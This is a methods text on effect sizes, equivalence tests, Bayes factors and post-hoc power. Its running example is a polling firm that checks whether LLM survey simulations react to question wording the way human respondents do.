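An effect size describes how large a difference is, whether or not it is statistically significant. Effect Size FAQ's *How to report effect size* (2022) says that there are, by some counts, more than 70 such measures, and that most describe either a difference between groups or the strength of an association. Four are common in studies that compare two wordings.

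| Measure | Definition | Usual cut-offs (small, medium, large) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Difference in averages divided by a standard deviation | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | Share of pairs in which the answer to the positive wording is higher, minus the share in which it is lower | 0.11, 0.28, 0.43 |
| Cramér's V | Strength of association in a table of counts, from 0 to 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 (for two wordings) |
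| Eta squared | Share of the variance in answers that the wording explains | 0.01, 0.06, 0.14 |

The rank-biserial correlation, which goes with the Mann–Whitney test, is calculated by comparing every answer to the positive wording with every answer to the negative one. If 60 percent of people support a program under the positive wording and 50 percent under the negative, the answer to the positive wording is more supportive in 30 percent of pairs and less supportive in 20 percent, so the correlation is the difference, 0.10. For two separate groups it is identical to Cliff's delta, as the documentation for the easystats statistical software packages notes. *Non Parametric Effect Sizes* recommends reporting such a measure with rank tests, because Cohen's d relies on averages and standard deviations that those tests don't estimate.

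Cramér's V goes with the chi-square test. For a table with two wordings, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

where χ² is the test statistic and n is the total number of answers. In the earlier example, 300 of 500 simulated respondents supported a program under one wording and 282 of 500 under the other, which gives V = 0.04. That is well below the cut-off for "small," yet a shift of 3.6 points would decide many referendums. V also depends on the overall level of support. Raising support from 95 to 98 percent gives V = 0.08, twice as large a value for a smaller shift.

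Eta squared is an effect size used with analysis of variance, which compares averages across groups. For two equal groups, it equals d² / (d² + 4). Human framing effects near 0.10 standard deviations therefore correspond to an eta squared of about 0.0025, so wording explains about a quarter of one percent of the variance.

Many papers instead report *partial* eta squared, which leaves out variance explained by other factors. This can make a simulation look more sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose wording explains 1 percent of the variance in answers from both people and the simulation, but party explains 10 percent among people and 60 percent in the simulation. Partial eta squared for wording is then 0.011 for people (1/90) and 0.025 for the simulation (1/40), only because the simulated respondents follow their party more closely.

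The cut-offs in the table are conventions that researchers adopted for lack of anything better, and they vary by source. In a University of North Dakota handout, a medium eta squared is 0.05 for one design and 0.06 for another. The rank-biserial cut-offs are the ones Fiel Peres suggests in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, proposes judging an effect against others reported in the same field. By that standard, a framing effect of 0.10 is typical of the spending arguments Hopkins and Mummolo tested, although it falls below Cohen's cut-off for "small." This comparison relies on the field's published results, which for framing are probably inflated.

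### One difference, several values of d

Cohen's d depends on which standard deviation goes in the denominator. Dividing the firm's 1.0-point difference by the 50-point standard deviation of single answers gives d = 0.02. Dividing it by the 6.8-point standard deviation of the ten policy differences gives 0.15. Researchers call the second version d_z, and the power of a paired test depends on it.

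Both numbers are correct. The first compares the effect of wording with the variation among individual answers, and the second compares it with the variation in that effect across policies. The label for a given d_z also depends on which benchmarks are used. Lakens offers two sets, in which "small" starts at 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, and says that there is no objectively correct choice. The firm's 0.15 would count as small only under the second set.

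The value of d_z also depends on how many answers the firm collects, because chance adds more noise to the ten differences when there are fewer answers. The same 1.0-point average would give a d_z of 0.09 with 50 answers per wording and policy, and 0.16 with 5,000.

An effect can look very different in d_z than in its original units, as other studies' results show. In the multiple-choice test of political premises by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the gap between pro-side and anti-side answers was 1.06 points for Falcon 3 10B and 0.95 for Gemma 3 27B, a difference of about 10%. Dividing each gap by the spread of the model's 23 topic-country differences gives a d_z of 2.3 for Falcon and 1.5 for Gemma. By this measure Falcon looks about 50% more sensitive, mostly because its gap was more consistent from topic to topic. For Qwen 3.6 27B, with a gap of 1.26 points, d_z is 3.4, more than four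 times the cut-off for a large effect.

#### When simulated answers are too alike

A narrow spread of answers inflates Cohen's d, which divides the shift in answers by their standard deviation. Hullman and colleagues note that several studies have found less variance in models' answers than in people's, and that this distorts both standardized effects and significance tests. The prompt itself can narrow the spread. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found, across 1,310 questionnaire items, that asking models to simulate humans reduced the variance by about 61 percent compared with neutral prompting. For the same shift, that reduction would make d about 1.6 times as large.

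Suppose the positive wording raises the average rating of a policy from 3.00 to 3.25, both among people and in a simulation. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.25 for people and 0.50 for the simulation, Cohen's d is 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the simulation. Comparing the two values of d would wrongly suggest that the simulation exaggerates the framing effect, when the average rating shifted by the same amount in both.

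Dividing both shifts by the human standard deviation avoids this problem by putting them in the same units. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* used this method. The standard deviation should come from the same question and population, since a group that mostly agrees has a smaller spread than the public as a whole.

A rank-based measure can also make a small shift look large. On a seven-point scale, ChatGPT rated a medicine 5 every time after the positive description and 4 every time after the negative one. The rank-biserial correlation is 1, the largest possible value, even though the ratings shifted by only one point. Reporting the shift in points is clearer.

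### Testing whether an effect is negligible

No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a researcher can try to rule out effects large enough to matter. This approach became established in drug research, where a company might need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual method, which Schuirmann described in 1987, uses two one-sided tests.

The firm first picks the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. It then tests whether the true difference is above −Δ and whether it is below Δ:

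t₁ = (difference + Δ) / standard error

t₂ = (difference − Δ) / standard error

With ten policies, the firm needs t₁ above 1.83 and t₂ below −1.83 to keep each test's error rate at 5 percent. If Δ is 5 points, t₁ is 2.86 and t₂ is −1.90, so the firm can conclude that the average difference is smaller than 5 points in either direction. If Δ is 3, t₁ still passes at 1.90, but t₂ is only −0.95 (p = 0.18), so the firm can't rule out an advantage of 3 points or more for the positive wording.

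The 90 percent confidence interval gives the same answers with less arithmetic. It runs from −2.9 to 4.9 points, which is inside ±5 but not ±3. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because that leaves 5 percent on each side, one side for each test. Both tests have to succeed, so running two of them requires no correction.

Combining this test with an ordinary one leads to four possible conclusions, which the table shows for a Δ of 3 points. The first row is the firm's result, and the others are invented.

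| Difference (points) | Policies | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −3.8 to 5.8 | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 | 46 | −1.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Too small to matter, if it exists |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Real but too small to matter |
| 4.0 | 46 | 2.3 to 5.7 | 2.0 to 6.0 | Real, and may be large enough to matter |

An even larger difference could have an interval entirely above 3 points, which would show that it is big enough to matter. Isager recommends three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the chosen range without increasing the error rate.

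Equivalence tests are just as vulnerable to the wrong unit of analysis as ordinary tests. If the firm pooled its 10,000 answers, the standard error would be 1.0 point and the 90 percent interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.6. The firm would then report that wording changes accuracy by less than 3 points, but it would have shown this only for the ten policies it tested.

To test a Δ of 3 points with 80 percent power, the firm needs about 45 policies, assuming the true difference is zero. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* warns against assuming this just because it gives the smallest sample. If the true difference is 1 point, the firm needs more than 70 policies.

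### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

Testing whether a simulation reacts to wording as people do requires a bound on how far its framing effect can be from the human one. The size of the human effect is a natural starting point for choosing that bound, which has to be smaller than the effect itself. On a yes/no question with support near 50 percent, a human effect of 0.10 standard deviations is 5 points. If the test accepted any framing effect within 6 points of that, a simulation that ignored wording entirely would pass.

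Half the human effect, 2.5 points, would be a more sensible bound, but by Lakens's formula the firm would need nearly 7,000 people per wording to test it for a single policy, even if the simulated effect had no sampling error. Most studies of subtle wording changes can't recruit nearly that many people. They can still test a looser bound, as long as they report how large a difference it allows.

When a result will inform a decision, costs and benefits can set the bound. In the textbook chapter's example, analysts compared the price of a cognitive training program for drivers over 75, $247.50 per driver, with the cost and likelihood of accidents. They found the program would be worthwhile if it cut collision risk by 25 percent. Similarly, if the polling firm must retest its questionnaires to switch to the more accurate wording, and would switch only for at least 3 more correct answers per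 100, then Δ is 3 points.

#### The objection that bounds are arbitrary

A critic can fairly object that researchers can claim equivalence just by choosing wide bounds. Lakens's fallback is open to this objection. Where neither theory nor practice suggests a bound, he proposes using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to test reliably. For the firm's ten policies, that would be roughly 7 points. The result would pass easily, but a pollster would learn little of interest from it.

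Lakens replies that wide bounds at least reveal a study's weakness, and that anyone who cares about smaller effects can run a larger study. This is reasonable for experiments on people, where each participant costs money. It works less well for simulations, because answers cost so little that a modeler's resources hardly limit the sample size. The feasible bound on a model's reaction to one prompt could shrink to a tiny fraction of a point and still not be relevant to a decision.

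A related proposal, Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes," has the same difficulty. In a replication, the bound is set at the effect size that the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. Lakens applies this to a claim that exposure to organic food makes people's moral judgments harsher. The original experiment had 21 people per group, and a replication with about 90 per group ruled out effects larger than 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. The rule is useful for checking a small human study, but a simulated experiment with 5,000 answers per wording has a 33 percent chance of detecting effects too small to matter, so the bound would be far too strict.

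The best way to avoid arbitrary bounds is to set the bounds before seeing the data and explain the choice. A firm that settled on 5 points after seeing an upper limit of 4.9 would be fooling itself. Publishing the interval also lets readers apply their own bounds.

Bounds should be in the original units where possible, as both Lakens and the textbook chapter advise, because a standardized bound depends on which spread is used to calculate it. If the firm set its bound at d = 0.2, the conventional "small" effect, the bound would be 10 points using the spread of single answers but about 1.4 points using the spread of policy differences. The firm's result would pass comfortably with the first bound and fail with the second.

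### Bayes factors

Lakens suggests reporting Bayesian results alongside equivalence tests, because the two answer different questions. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data were four times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect. But to calculate it, the researcher has to specify how large the effect would be if it existed.

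The firm might assume that differences in accuracy between wordings follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it also treats the standard error of 2.1 as exact, BF₀₁ is 1.6, so the data barely favor either hypothesis. With an assumed standard deviation of 10 points, the same data would give a BF₀₁ of 4.4, which many researchers would call moderate evidence for no effect. The second assumption makes the hypothesis of an effect look worse because it gives a lot of weight to very large differences, which the result counts against. Anyone reporting a Bayes factor for a null should therefore also report the assumed effect sizes and the results under other plausible assumptions.

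Another Bayesian method is closer to an equivalence test. The researcher combines the data with a prior assumption to get a range of credible values, then checks whether the whole range falls within the bounds. Under the 3-point assumption, the firm starts with a 68 percent probability that the true difference is within 3 points, and the data raise this to about 90 percent. The 95 percent credible range is −2.7 to 4.0, so the result remains inconclusive. With a broad prior, this method and the equivalence test usually agree closely. The Bayesian method is most useful when the firm has good earlier evidence about similar policies.

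### Power calculated after the fact

Some researchers respond to a null by calculating the study's power from the effect they observed. They reason that a null is more believable when this "observed power" is high. The firm's observed power is about 7 percent, meaning that a study like its own would reach significance about 7 percent of the time if the true difference were exactly 1.0 point.

Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power can't help interpret a null result, because it is determined by the p-value alone. At p = 0.05, observed power is about 50 percent, and it falls as the p-value rises, so a nonsignificant result from a standard test never has high observed power.

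Judging a null result by its observed power also leads to a contradiction. If two studies have the same sample size and the same nonsignificant difference, but answers vary less in the first, then the first has the smaller p-value and so the stronger evidence against "no effect". But it also has the higher observed power, which is supposed to make its null result more convincing.

Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. The firm had 80 percent power to detect a difference of 6.7 points, but a nonsignificant result does not show that the true difference is smaller than that. In this case the interval does exclude 6.7, since it ends at 5.8. If the observed difference had been 4.0 points, however, the result would still have been nonsignificant and the interval would have run from −0.8 to 8.8, so a true difference of 6.7 would have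 been plausible.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticizes a double standard in which researchers treat power calculations as always desirable before a study but suspect afterward. The criticism has some merit. Power for a difference chosen independently of the observed result, such as the 24 percent for a true difference of 3 points, describes the study's design, so it is informative whenever the firm calculates it. It can show that ten policies were too few and help the firm plan a better study. The confidence interval is enough for judging which differences remain plausible after the current study.

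### Reporting a null

The textbook chapter advises against phrases such as "no effect," or vague statements that two groups gave "similar" results, even after a successful equivalence test. When neither the ordinary test nor the equivalence test is significant, it recommends calling the finding inconclusive. The polling firm could write:

> Across ten policies, the simulation matched people's answers 1.0 percentage point more often under the positive wording (95 percent confidence interval −3.8 to 5.8, with policies as the unit of analysis). Before collecting the data, we chose 3 points as the smallest difference that would make us change our wording. The 90 percent interval, −2.9 to 4.9, extends beyond 3 points, so the result is inconclusive. The true difference appears to vary between policies, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

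The report should also give the spread of both human and simulated answers. It should give the accuracy under each wording so that readers can check for a ceiling effect. If it includes a standardized effect size, it should specify which standard deviation is in the denominator. For a framing effect, it should show the human and simulated shifts side by side in the same units, with an interval for the difference between them.

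The result for each policy would be the most useful addition. Lakens notes that narrow bounds often require more data than one study can provide, so researchers may have to combine several. Five studies like this one, each with a new set of ten policies, would together provide enough data to test a bound of 3 points.
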